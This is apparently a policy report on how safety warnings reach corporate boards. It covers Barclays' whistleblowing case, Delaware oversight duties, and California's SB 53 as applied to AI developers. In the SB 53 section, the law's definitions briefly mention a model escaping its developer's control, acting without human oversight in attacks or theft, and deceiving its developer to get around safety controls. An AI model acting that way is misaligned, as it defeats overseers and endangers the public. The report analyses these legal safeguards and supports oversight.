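- **July 27.** Contacts in the United States supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage.
- **August 3.** The security team reported that it could not get video of the purchase and had not identified the author.

Staley had not tried to identify who wrote the second letter because its writers claimed to be employees, and Barclays' policy at the time protected only employees. He thought the first writer was an outsider with a grudge. But he also thought the same people had probably written both letters, and the FCA held that he should have seen that identifying one writer could expose the others.

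The board did not learn of the search until early 2017, when an employee raised a concern about the bank's whistleblowing procedures, according to Barclays (2017). The directors hired a law firm to investigate and notified the regulators. They concluded that Staley had honestly but mistakenly believed he was allowed to identify the author. They gave him a written reprimand, declared their unanimous confidence in him and promised a large pay cut, which came to £500,000 according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*.

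### Penalties and conditions

In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Staley a total of £642,430, in their first case under the Senior Managers Regime. Each regulator set its penalty at 10% of his annual income of about £4.6 million and took off 30% because he settled early, so together the fines came to about 14% of a year's income. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity. As the subject of some of the allegations, he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the investigation. (The FCA later banned him from senior roles in finance over a different letter, one that Barclays had sent to the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.)

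The regulators did not fine Barclays. Instead they imposed conditions, with the bank's agreement, that were the first of their kind. The PRA's *Written Notice* (2018) required Barclays to report for each of the years 2018 to 2020 on:

- every whistleblowing case with allegations against a senior manager or director, including who oversaw the investigation and what they concluded;
- every attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower; and
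- every allegation of retaliation against a whistleblower.

The champion also had to sign a certificate each year stating that these reports were accurate, that senior managers and directors had completed whistleblowing training, and that the bank's systems met the PRA's rules, or else list the deficiencies. If the champion was absent, the head of compliance or an executive director could sign instead. This exception weakens the safeguard because it lets management certify its own compliance.

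New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $15 million in December 2018, and its findings were harder on the rest of the leadership. According to KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case*, the regulator criticized the directors for failing to keep Staley out of the investigation and for not supervising it themselves. Staley's chief of staff had attended the June 29 meeting but raised no objection when Staley said in July that he would resume the search. Barclays trained its staff on whistleblowing every year but exempted its most senior managers and its directors. One influential employee had made it known that people who complained anonymously did not deserve a hearing.

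Barclays had most of the right whistleblowing arrangements, including an anonymous hotline, a dedicated team and a champion to oversee them. Cooley and Robinson (2019), in *New York Issues Whistleblower Guidance to All DFS-Regulated Institutions*, point to a gap in the guidance for complaints that involved senior management and might reach senior managers or directors. Barclays later adopted procedures to avoid escalating a complaint to the person it was about and to recognize complaints that arrived outside the usual channels.

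### What Barclays reveals about the rule

The first letter reached a director unscreened on the day it arrived, which is more than most whistleblowing systems promise. But the directors then discussed it with the chief executive and did not exclude him from what followed. A route to the board can work as intended and still leave the whistleblower exposed if directors tend to just ask the accused executive for his side and move on.

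The champion's monthly report was evidently meant to support independent oversight, but the whistleblowing team sent it to Staley, a subject of one of the complaints it summarized. The report did not identify who wrote the complaints, but it should have alerted him that both cases were still open. A champion whose reports also go to the chief executive is not an independent recipient in any strong sense. The FCA's guidance tells firms to consider how to manage conflicts of interest, but it does not require them to withhold reports from an accused executive.

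Some people in the security team and in Staley's office knew about the second search, but as far as the published findings show, none of them told a director for about five months. The board acted quickly once an employee raised a concern, so the weak point seems to have been getting someone to speak up.

Most of the current rules were not yet in force, so it would be unfair to judge them by these events. Since September 2016 firms have had to accept concerns from any person, so a chief executive could no longer argue that a shareholder's letter falls outside the system. The regulators were also able to punish Staley without proving that he had been dishonest. But that is better evidence for the Senior Managers Regime than for the champion, because the conduct rule he broke would have applied to him even if Barclays had never appointed a champion.

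### The FCA's 2018 review

Later in 2018 the FCA published *Retail and Wholesale Banking*, a review of how a range of retail banks and some wholesale banks had applied the rules. The review uses "all," "most," "many" and "some" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell whether "most" means 55% of the banks or 95%.

All the banks had appointed a suitably senior and independent champion, and most champions understood the job. Most banks had produced the annual report for the board, but some were still preparing their first about two years after the requirement began. Some reports had too little information or analysis, particularly at banks with few cases. Directors at those banks arguably most need an explanation, since having few cases doesn't necessarily mean having few problems.

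Investigations were weaker. Most banks needed to document and improve how they investigated concerns so that they assessed and escalated them consistently. Most gave managers and investigators the same training as other staff. Some had wrongly told employees that they had to report internally before going to the FCA.

The review also found some good practices. One bank monitored whistleblowers' employment records for 12 to 18 months after an investigation to see whether they had suffered for speaking up. At another, the champion had contacted some whistleblowers directly to ask whether they had. One bank used an outside hotline provider that withheld callers' contact details from the bank, so investigators could put questions to whistleblowers without knowing who they were.

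The FCA has labeled the review historical since August 2025, and there appears to be no later review like it. Barclays' reports to the regulators might have shown whether a bank improves when regulators watch it closely, but they were confidential.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The champion's duties have hardly changed in ten years. The FCA last amended SYSC 18 on January 19, 2026, but only to update a list of whistleblowing obligations under other laws so that it refers to the new regulations on public share offers. The provisions on the champion still date from 2016 and 2018. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds sexual harassment to the subjects of a protected disclosure, which automatically widens what counts as a reportable concern. The Senior Managers Regime is less settled. In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators consulted on simplifying it.

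### Box-ticking and dependence on management

Critics can fairly call the champion role a formality. Appointing a director takes one board resolution, and every bank in the FCA's 2018 review had done it. Yet the FCA found that many had not fully implemented or sufficiently considered the requirements of SYSC 18. It praised champions for being able to explain why a culture of speaking up matters, but that ability is weak evidence that a junior trader would dare to speak up.

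The FCA would reply that champions were providing real independent oversight, and it had some evidence for this. Champions had started a number of banks' reviews of their own whistleblowing arrangements, and some banks had brought in whistleblowing charities to carry them out. A director who asks such a charity to look for faults is doing more than meeting a formal requirement. But the FCA did not compare these banks with banks that had no champion, so some of this might have happened without champions.

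The champion relies mostly on what management passes on. At Barclays, the whistleblowing team reported to the head of compliance and also wrote the champion's monthly report. If the team misclassifies a complaint, or an executive interferes with it, the report may still look normal.

The rules offer ways around this. The champion can take independent legal advice, and the staff who run the channel must be trained in how to help the champion when asked. Nothing prevents a champion from reading a sample of closed files or calling the people who made the reports. These powers are useful to a champion who is already suspicious, but the champion doesn't have to use them, and a busy non-executive who sees nothing odd in the monthly report has little reason to. The conditions placed on Barclays were better designed in this respect because the champion had to personally certify that a list of complaints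 against senior managers was complete, which gave the champion a good reason to check.

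## Delaware law: directors' duty to hear about safety

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware as public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also commit them to a public purpose. In the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated decides what its directors owe it. Delaware's courts have developed a duty of oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems. Shareholders enforce this duty by suing, and Delaware has no regulator like the FCA that approves directors and fines them. Alphabet's directors owe the same duty. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and SpaceX in Texas, so Delaware precedents do not bind their boards.

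### The duty of oversight

The duty dates from 1996, when the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, approved a settlement with the directors of Caremark, a health care company. Caremark had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen thought the directors had probably done nothing wrong, but he wrote that a board has to try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting important information to the directors in time.

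The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit against the directors of a bank whose employees had failed to comply with a federal law against money laundering. Directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- they never put any reporting system or controls in place; or
- they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring warning signs.

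Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith. A director who tried and did a poor job has not breached the duty. In *Stone*, the directors won even though the bank had paid $50 million in fines, because the board had set up procedures and received periodic reports. Bad faith also matters because Delaware lets a company's charter shield its directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and the courts treat a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty.

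These suits are usually "derivative," meaning a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Since the board normally decides whether the company sues, the shareholder must first persuade the court that the directors could not decide impartially. Many oversight suits fail at this point. Allen himself said the theory was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win a judgment on.

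### Blue Bell: listeria tests the directors never saw

For more than a decade after *Stone*, oversight claims rarely got past a motion to dismiss. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), which concerned a shareholder's allegations about Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people.

Managers had plenty of warning. From 2009, federal and state inspectors reported problems such as condensation dripping into cartons waiting to be filled. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Former employees later told reporters that managers had ignored complaints about conditions at the Texas plant.

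Almost none of this reached the board. The January 2014 minutes contain nothing about two worrying laboratory results from the previous two weeks. In April the directors heard about "a good report" from an environmental regulator, and in September they heard that a sanitation audit had gone well. The board met on February 19, 2015, the day swabs at the Texas plant tested positive, but did not discuss listeria. It first discussed listeria six days later, after a recall had begun.

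The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside audits and regular reports to the board on operations, so the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining about how well the system worked. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine answered that the manual and audits were management's actions and didn't show that the board had met its own duty. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company that made essentially one product, yet the board had no committee on it, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

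The ruling only allowed the case to proceed, and the case took almost seven more years to reach trial. In the meantime, Blue Bell pleaded guilty to two misdemeanors and a court ordered it to pay $17.25 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Blue Bell Creameries Ordered To Pay $17.25 Million In Criminal Penalties*. *Blue Bell Settles Investor Lawsuit for $60M* (Pusey, 2020) reported that a separate suit by investors in a Blue Bell partnership ended in a $60 million settlement.

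The Blue Bell trial in early 2026 was the first on an oversight claim to run to completion. One executive testified that the company had found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and released the products for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). But when the trial closed in late March, with the ruling still to come, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable. Blue Bell may have gone to trial partly because it was short of insurance. At many other companies, insurers have paid to settle such claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026).

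### Boeing: safety reports that stopped at management

A Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

Some Boeing staff had seen the danger years earlier. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked by email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, worried instead about rushed production. He urged the head of the 737 program to pause the line in June 2018, wrote to the chief executive after the first crash, and wrote to the board in February 2019, a month before the second crash. Whether the factory problems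 contributed to the crashes is still disputed.

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the shareholders' claim against Boeing's directors. As at Blue Bell, no board committee was responsible for safety. The audit committee dealt mostly with financial risk. Management reported to the board on safety only occasionally, and mostly gave good news. Boeing's internal safety review bodies reported to managers and had no link to the board. Employees had no system for bringing safety concerns to the directors. The decision is the closest a Delaware court has come to treating the lack of a route for employees as part of a board's failure.

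Zurn also held that the shareholders had a claim that the directors ignored a warning. The directors must have known about the first crash, but the board held its first call about it more than three weeks later and made attendance optional, and the directors put off any investigation of their own. On the facts alleged, they treated the crash mainly as a public relations and legal problem.

The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The directors admitted no wrongdoing. They paid nothing themselves, according to OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021).

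The settlement also created a route to the board through an ombudsperson program, which Boeing agreed to run for at least five years. The program is meant to give employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a way to raise work-related concerns, according to Carrier Management. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the shareholders, states in *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* that the ombudsperson reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, an executive. But the terms quoted by Ombuds Blog (2021) require a private meeting between the ombudsperson and the board's safety committee at least once a year. They also let the ombudsperson go to that committee at any time if management is not adequately addressing a problem.

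An AI developer could easily copy this arrangement. The ombudsperson screens the reports, so directors do not have to read them all, and no executive can stop a serious one from reaching the board. Staff may not trust the ombudsperson, however. In February 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA still questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems ensured open communication and protected employees from retaliation.

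### McDonald's: executives have to report upward

An engineer's concern usually reaches an executive long before it could reach a director. In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held that executives, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had sued the former head of human resources at McDonald's, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment at the company. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that directors depend on executives for information, so executives must make a good-faith effort to gather it within their own areas and to report serious warnings to more senior executives or the board. An executive may also have to report a warning outside their area if it is glaring enough.

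On this reasoning, a chief scientist at an AI company who learns that a model can help someone make a pathogen, and deliberately keeps this from the chief executive and the board, could be personally liable. But the bad-faith standard applies here too, so keeping quiet is probably not a breach if the chief scientist honestly thinks the engineer has misread the test. The ruling concerns a company's officers, a small group at the top that may not include the engineer's own manager.

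In March 2023 the court dismissed the McDonald's suit because the directors had responded to the harassment problem once they knew of it, and could therefore decide for themselves whether the company should sue its former executive.

### What an AI company's engineer gets from it

The duty of oversight gives employees no right to a hearing or to a particular reporting channel, even when an engineer wants to tell the directors that the company skipped a test for biological capabilities. Delaware's courts let the board design its own reporting system, so a quarterly safety briefing from the chief executive might be enough. The duty also does not protect the engineer from retaliation.

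Only shareholders can enforce this duty, and in practice they sue after something has gone wrong. An engineer who owns shares could sue, but stock options and unvested stock do not count. The suit is about the company's losses, so if a model contributes to an attack that kills many people, their deaths matter to the claim only to the extent that the company pays fines, damages or other costs as a result.

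The duty probably has most of its effect before any lawsuit, through the advice of company lawyers. A general counsel who has read the Boeing decision will want a safety committee, a regular agenda item on safety, and minutes that prove both. The same lawyer will worry about an engineer's email describing a specific danger, because if the directors receive it and ignore it, it may become evidence of bad faith. A clear written warning that reaches the board therefore changes the directors' legal position, at least a little.

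Directors who receive a safety warning can limit their legal risk fairly easily. If they discuss the warning, hear management's answer and release the model anyway, a court will probably regard that as a business decision, even if it was a bad one. The law also gives directors some reason to prefer general briefings to specific warnings, because it is easier to show that a director ignored something specific.

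### Whether model safety is "mission critical"

Shareholders in an AI developer would argue that *Marchand* fits their company well. Anthropic and OpenAI each earn nearly all their money from one family of products, and after a serious enough accident they could lose their customers' trust or the legal right to sell a model. Both companies have also said publicly for years that safety is central to their work, which would make it awkward for their directors to call it a side issue.

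Another Delaware case more closely resembles a dispute over model testing. Clovis Oncology had no products on the market and one very promising cancer drug. Its directors received reports suggesting that managers were inflating the drug's success rate by counting results that the trial's rules excluded. In 2019 the Court of Chancery allowed a claim that the directors had ignored these warnings to proceed. An AI company's board is in a similar position if it sees evaluation results that don't support management's safety claims.

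The main objection to applying the duty of oversight to AI safety is that the earlier cases involved ice cream, aircraft and drug trials, which are all heavily regulated. The duty grew out of failures to obey the law, and the Court of Chancery has been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks, such as Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. The nearest precedent for AI is a shareholder suit over the SolarWinds breach. The company's full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years, and the committee responsible for it had received one briefing. In 2022 the court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the claim, partly because the directors had not allowed the company to break any law. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

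This objection was stronger when AI developers' safety commitments were almost entirely voluntary. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that skips a promised test may be breaking the law. A court would still see a dangerous capability that no framework mentions as a business risk.

The argument is weaker for a diversified company. Alphabet, for example, could lose a model and still have its search engine. But diversification did not help Boeing's directors, even though the company also makes satellites and fighter jets.

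A court could well accept that model safety is mission critical for Anthropic or OpenAI and still dismiss a shareholder suit. Strine observed that shareholders usually lose because they must concede that the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors. Anthropic's board and the OpenAI foundation's board both have safety committees. A claim that the directors had no system at all would fail almost immediately unless the committee existed only on paper. Shareholders would instead need to show that the directors knew of a particular danger and consciously did nothing.

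### Public benefit status

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. (On safety questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission.) A director can hardly weigh the interests of people a model might injure without hearing about the danger. The statute partly supports this, because it protects a balancing decision only if the decision is informed, disinterested, and one that a person of sound judgment could approve.

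But only shareholders, not the people a model might injure, can sue to enforce the balance. They need at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares when that is less. At Anthropic, many investment funds would qualify. OpenAI is unlisted, and at its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, 2% would have cost $10 billion. Under the statute, if directors have no conflict of interest, failing to balance properly does not count as bad faith for the purpose of the charter's protection against damages, unless the charter provides otherwise. Public benefit status therefore gives shareholders a better argument that safety is central to the company, but probably not an easier route to damages.

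### Records and the 2025 amendments

Before shareholders can get any evidence through the lawsuit itself, they have to plead specific facts about what the directors knew. They usually get these facts through section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute, which lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect company records. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) says section 220 played an important part in the Boeing case, where the company handed over more than 44,000 documents before the shareholders filed their complaint.

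In March 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can now generally get only a defined set of formal records, including board and committee minutes, materials given to directors for their decisions, and financial statements. To get anything else, such as emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce something equivalent.

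This change would do fairly little harm to a suit like *Marchand*, where much of the evidence was what the board minutes left out. But it has become harder to prove what managers knew and did not pass on. In *Marchand*, some of that evidence about Blue Bell's managers came from government inspectors' reports, and nobody routinely inspects AI developers in the same way. If an engineer's warning stops at the research lead, shareholders may never learn of it unless someone leaks it or a regulator publishes it.

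No shareholder appears to have sued the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI for failing to oversee the safety of their models. The closest case involved Meta, which also develops AI models, but the claims against its directors were about users' privacy. The directors settled on the second day of trial in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court*. Anthropic's listing makes a suit more likely, because thousands of people can now become shareholders by buying the stock. They can generally sue only over failures that happen after they buy it.

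## California's SB 53: quarterly reports to officers and directors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Delaware's duty of oversight, by contrast, mostly leaves directors to decide what they need to hear. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code.

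State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 53 draws on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned at the time of the veto.

### Which companies, employees and risks

The whistleblower rules depend on four definitions:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total.
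- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.
- A covered employee is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents."
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

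An incident counts toward a catastrophic risk only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere and from lawful federal government activities, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

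A critical safety incident is usually something that has already gone wrong, such as a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or property loss, or a loss of control that causes a death. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

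In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. The list is probably longer now. Developers keep using more computing power, and the revenue test includes affiliates, so xAI's total now includes revenue from its owner, SpaceX.

### Subdivisions (a) to (d): protected reports and notices

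Subdivision (a) applies to every frontier developer, not only large ones. It bars the developer from using a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from raising concerns, and from retaliating against one who takes a concern to the Attorney General or federal authorities. It also protects internal reports to anyone with authority over the employee, and to other covered employees authorized to investigate or fix the problem.

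The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's safety and transparency rules. The rules require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a large developer commits in its framework to testing for biological capabilities and then skips the test, an engineer can report the violation without estimating how many people might die.

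Subdivision (b) prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. Subdivision (c) lets them use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

Under subdivision (d), the company must tell covered employees about these rights. It can display a notice in every workplace, with equivalents for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. Employees who receive the written notice also learn that the company considers them covered, which they can't tell from a displayed notice.

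### Subdivision (e): the channel and the quarterly report

Subdivision (e) applies only to large frontier developers and requires them to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can anonymously report a danger or violation described in subdivision (a). The employee only has to believe in good faith that the information shows such a danger or violation.

The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. Since that person may be anonymous, the channel must let the company reply without knowing who they are, for example through a web portal where the person logs in with a case number. The statute otherwise leaves the design to each company, and Anthropic and OpenAI have specified some of the details in their published policies.

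The disclosures and the company's responses to them "shall be shared with officers and directors" at least once each quarter. Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley has no equivalent requirement, so an audit committee can comply without any director reading a complaint. The duty to share does not apply to an officer or director whom a covered employee has accused of wrongdoing.

LawAI points out a mismatch between subdivisions (a) and (e). An engineer who honestly but unreasonably believes that a model is dangerous may use the channel under subdivision (e). But if the company identifies the engineer and retaliates, the engineer has no claim under subdivision (a), which requires reasonable cause.

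### How long a report can wait

The phrase "at least once each quarter" allows a company to share its reports with directors on the first day of one quarter and not again until the last day of the next, almost six months later.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 1, 2027 | The company shares all reports so far with its officers and directors, which takes care of the third quarter. |
| July 2 | An engineer reports that the company has skipped a biological test on a model due out in three weeks. |
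| July 23 | The company releases the model. |
| August 2 | The engineer's first monthly update is due. |
| September 2 to December 2 | Four more monthly updates fall due. |
| December 31 | The company reaches its last day to share the report with directors. |

The report waits 182 days, and the directors see it 161 days after the release. By then the engineer should have received five updates.

A court might well reject this reading and hold that no more than three months may pass between one sharing and the next. The directors would then have to receive the report by October 1, after 91 days. By that date the engineer should have had two updates, but the model would already have been on the market for ten weeks.

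SB 53 sets much shorter deadlines for reporting safety incidents to authorities. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A state agency may therefore hear about an incident months before the company's directors have to see the warning that preceded it. A company can send its directors an urgent report the same day, but section 1107.1 doesn't require it to.

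### Full reports or summaries

Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's guide for employers, describes the duty as one to share "summaries" of disclosures and responses. Subdivision (e) doesn't use that word and refers to the disclosures and responses themselves. The better reading is that directors must get what the employee actually wrote, because the Legislature asked for summaries elsewhere in SB 53 when it wanted them. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally.

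A slide that reads "one safety report, under investigation" does not share the disclosure in any ordinary sense, though a company could argue that "shared" is a loose word. The company could reasonably remove details that might identify an anonymous engineer.

The statute also refers to "officers and directors" without specifying that it means all of them, so a company might try sending the reports to only two friendly directors. The exception for accused officers and directors counts against that reading, since it would hardly be necessary unless all the others had to receive the reports.

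A more serious problem is that, read literally, the law entitles only the directors of the legal entity that trained the model to the reports. If that entity is a subsidiary, its board may consist of a few of the parent company's executives. Reports from xAI's engineers might go to xAI's directors and never reach the independent directors of SpaceX. At OpenAI, the safety committee that can halt a release belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the commercial company's. SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue in its test for large developers, but it does not require anyone to inform affiliates' directors.

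### A letter to an independent director

If the engineer does not trust the channel, they might write to an independent director instead. Subdivision (a) does not mention directors, and an independent director is not an employee, so the letter is protected only if the director counts as "a person with authority over the covered employee."

The company could argue that a single director has no such authority, because a board ordinarily acts by majority vote. The engineer could answer that the directors together have authority over everyone at the company, and that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. The engineer's argument seems somewhat stronger, because it would make little sense to protect a complaint to a team leader but not one to the board. Still, no court appears to have decided the question, and few engineers would want theirs to be the first case. A letter to the whole board would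 be safer, and a report to the Attorney General would clearly qualify.

Subdivision (a) has another gap, which looks like a drafting accident. When an employee reports to a colleague who has no authority over them, it protects the report only if the colleague is also a covered employee and can investigate or fix the problem. The in-house lawyer who runs the reporting channel may not be covered, because the lawyer may not be responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and an outside hotline provider is not an employee at all. LawAI reads the section as clearly prohibiting retaliation against people who are qualified to use the channel. That is surely what the Legislature intended, but a company could still dispute it.

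Legislators cut protection for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, according to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. A nondisclosure agreement can therefore stop an evaluator from taking a concern to the board of the company whose model it tested.

### When the accused executive's allies screen reports

At Barclays, the chief executive received a monthly report that summarized complaints about him. SB 53 might not have prevented this, because its exception removes the company's duty to share disclosures with an accused officer but does not forbid sharing them.

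The exception also applies only if the employee alleges wrongdoing by a particular officer or director. An engineer who writes that "the launch decision was reckless" without naming the research lead has probably not triggered the exception. An engineer who accuses every director of ignoring a danger may have removed the company's duty to show the report to any of them, though the company would still have to show it to the officers.

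The law also does not prevent an accused executive's deputy from running the channel. LawAI notes that the statute does not define a "reasonable" process, and that employees may hesitate to report if the legal department or a potentially accused executive runs it. The deputy has less freedom than a compliance officer under Sarbanes-Oxley, because SB 53 does not allow anyone to withhold a qualifying disclosure from the directors. But someone has to decide which disclosures qualify. If the deputy classifies the engineer's report as an ordinary disagreement about product quality, the directors may never learn of it.

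Companies may also be able to work out who made an anonymous report, particularly if they restrict the channel to a small safety team. LawAI observes that the law does not explicitly bar them from trying.

### What directors must do once they know

SB 53 does not require directors to read the reports, discuss them, reply to them or delay a release. The company has to investigate in some sense, because it must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who raised the concern, but it could truthfully report that it has taken no action.

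Delaware's duty of oversight makes the quarterly reports more useful, because directors could be sued for ignoring the specific written warnings in them. Shareholders may also be able to obtain the reports if they are in the board's papers. But directors can discuss a warning and accept management's answer with little legal risk.

### Remedies and penalties

Subdivisions (f) to (i) help an employee who goes to court. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. In a retaliation case, once the employee shows that the protected report contributed to the company's action, the burden of proof shifts to the company, as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley.

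SB 53's provisions on injunctions are unusually favorable to employees. A covered employee can ask for a temporary order as soon as the case begins, and only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other covered employees from asserting their rights. An order stays in force during an appeal, so a company that fires an engineer may have to reinstate them while the case continues.

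Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the section does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that it still allows companies to send disputes to arbitration. Subdivision (j) preserves remedies under other California laws, which should fill some of these gaps. Greenberg Traurig accordingly advises employers that employees may seek damages. According to LawAI, the state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for a violation of the whistleblower rules, which is a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million.

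SB 53 is better known for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. They do not appear to apply to a company that never opens a channel or never tells its directors about the reports. The penalty provision covers a large developer that:

- fails to publish or transmit a document required by the Act's transparency chapter;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework;
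- fails to report a critical safety incident; or
- fails to comply with its own safety framework.

The duty to run the channel is in the Labor Code, outside that chapter, and is not on the list. The last item could still cover it indirectly. Frameworks must describe the company's internal governance practices, and a company that promises in its framework to send safety reports to the board would risk a penalty if it broke the promise. For that reason, a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the promise out.

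A covered employee could also sue over the channel itself. Subdivision (f) allows attorney's fees for a successful action over any violation of the section, and subdivision (h) allows injunctions, so a court could presumably order a company to open a channel or send the reports to its directors. But the employee would have difficulty finding out that the company hadn't sent them, because the monthly update must describe the investigation and the company's response but need not mention whether any director has seen the report.

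### The critics' case

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, as well as contractors, board members and officers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the removal of contractors among many changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes dropped mandatory independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, traced much of the narrowing of the whistleblower provisions to amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025. Wiener told the outlet that he could not recall the details.

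Critics object first that SB 53 may cover too few people. LawAI thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work involves AI safety, and that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security. But a court could limit coverage to the few employees assigned to catastrophic risks. A product engineer who happens to discover a dangerous capability might not qualify, and a contractor who finds it while testing the model almost certainly does not. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads, and found that those laws protect both employees and contractors who report safety hazards.

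They also object to the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball." This overstates the problem, because the employee needs reasonable cause to believe the risk meets the threshold, not proof. An engineer with good evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen could probably satisfy that requirement without a precise estimate.

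The threshold is a bigger obstacle for smaller or more scattered harms. In LawAI's example, a model threatens hundreds of lives through separate events at different times, and these might not count as a single incident. A cyberattack that a human directs would not count, however large. Employees who cannot tell whether their concern qualifies may keep quiet.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone gets hurt. The Public Press reported that the law mostly protects warnings only after harm has occurred, which seems to be a misreading. Most critical safety incidents, as the law defines them, do involve actual harm, but the law uses that definition to identify which employees are covered.

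Ganz and Koch object instead that the law relies too heavily on employees. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. If it later discovers a specific new danger, it does not have to tell the state until the danger has caused harm, so the responsibility for warning anyone falls on staff who may lose their careers over it.

### The defenders' reply

Wiener has argued that the law is bold because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. This protection goes beyond California's general whistleblower law, although, as the Public Press pointed out, other industries have had it for years.

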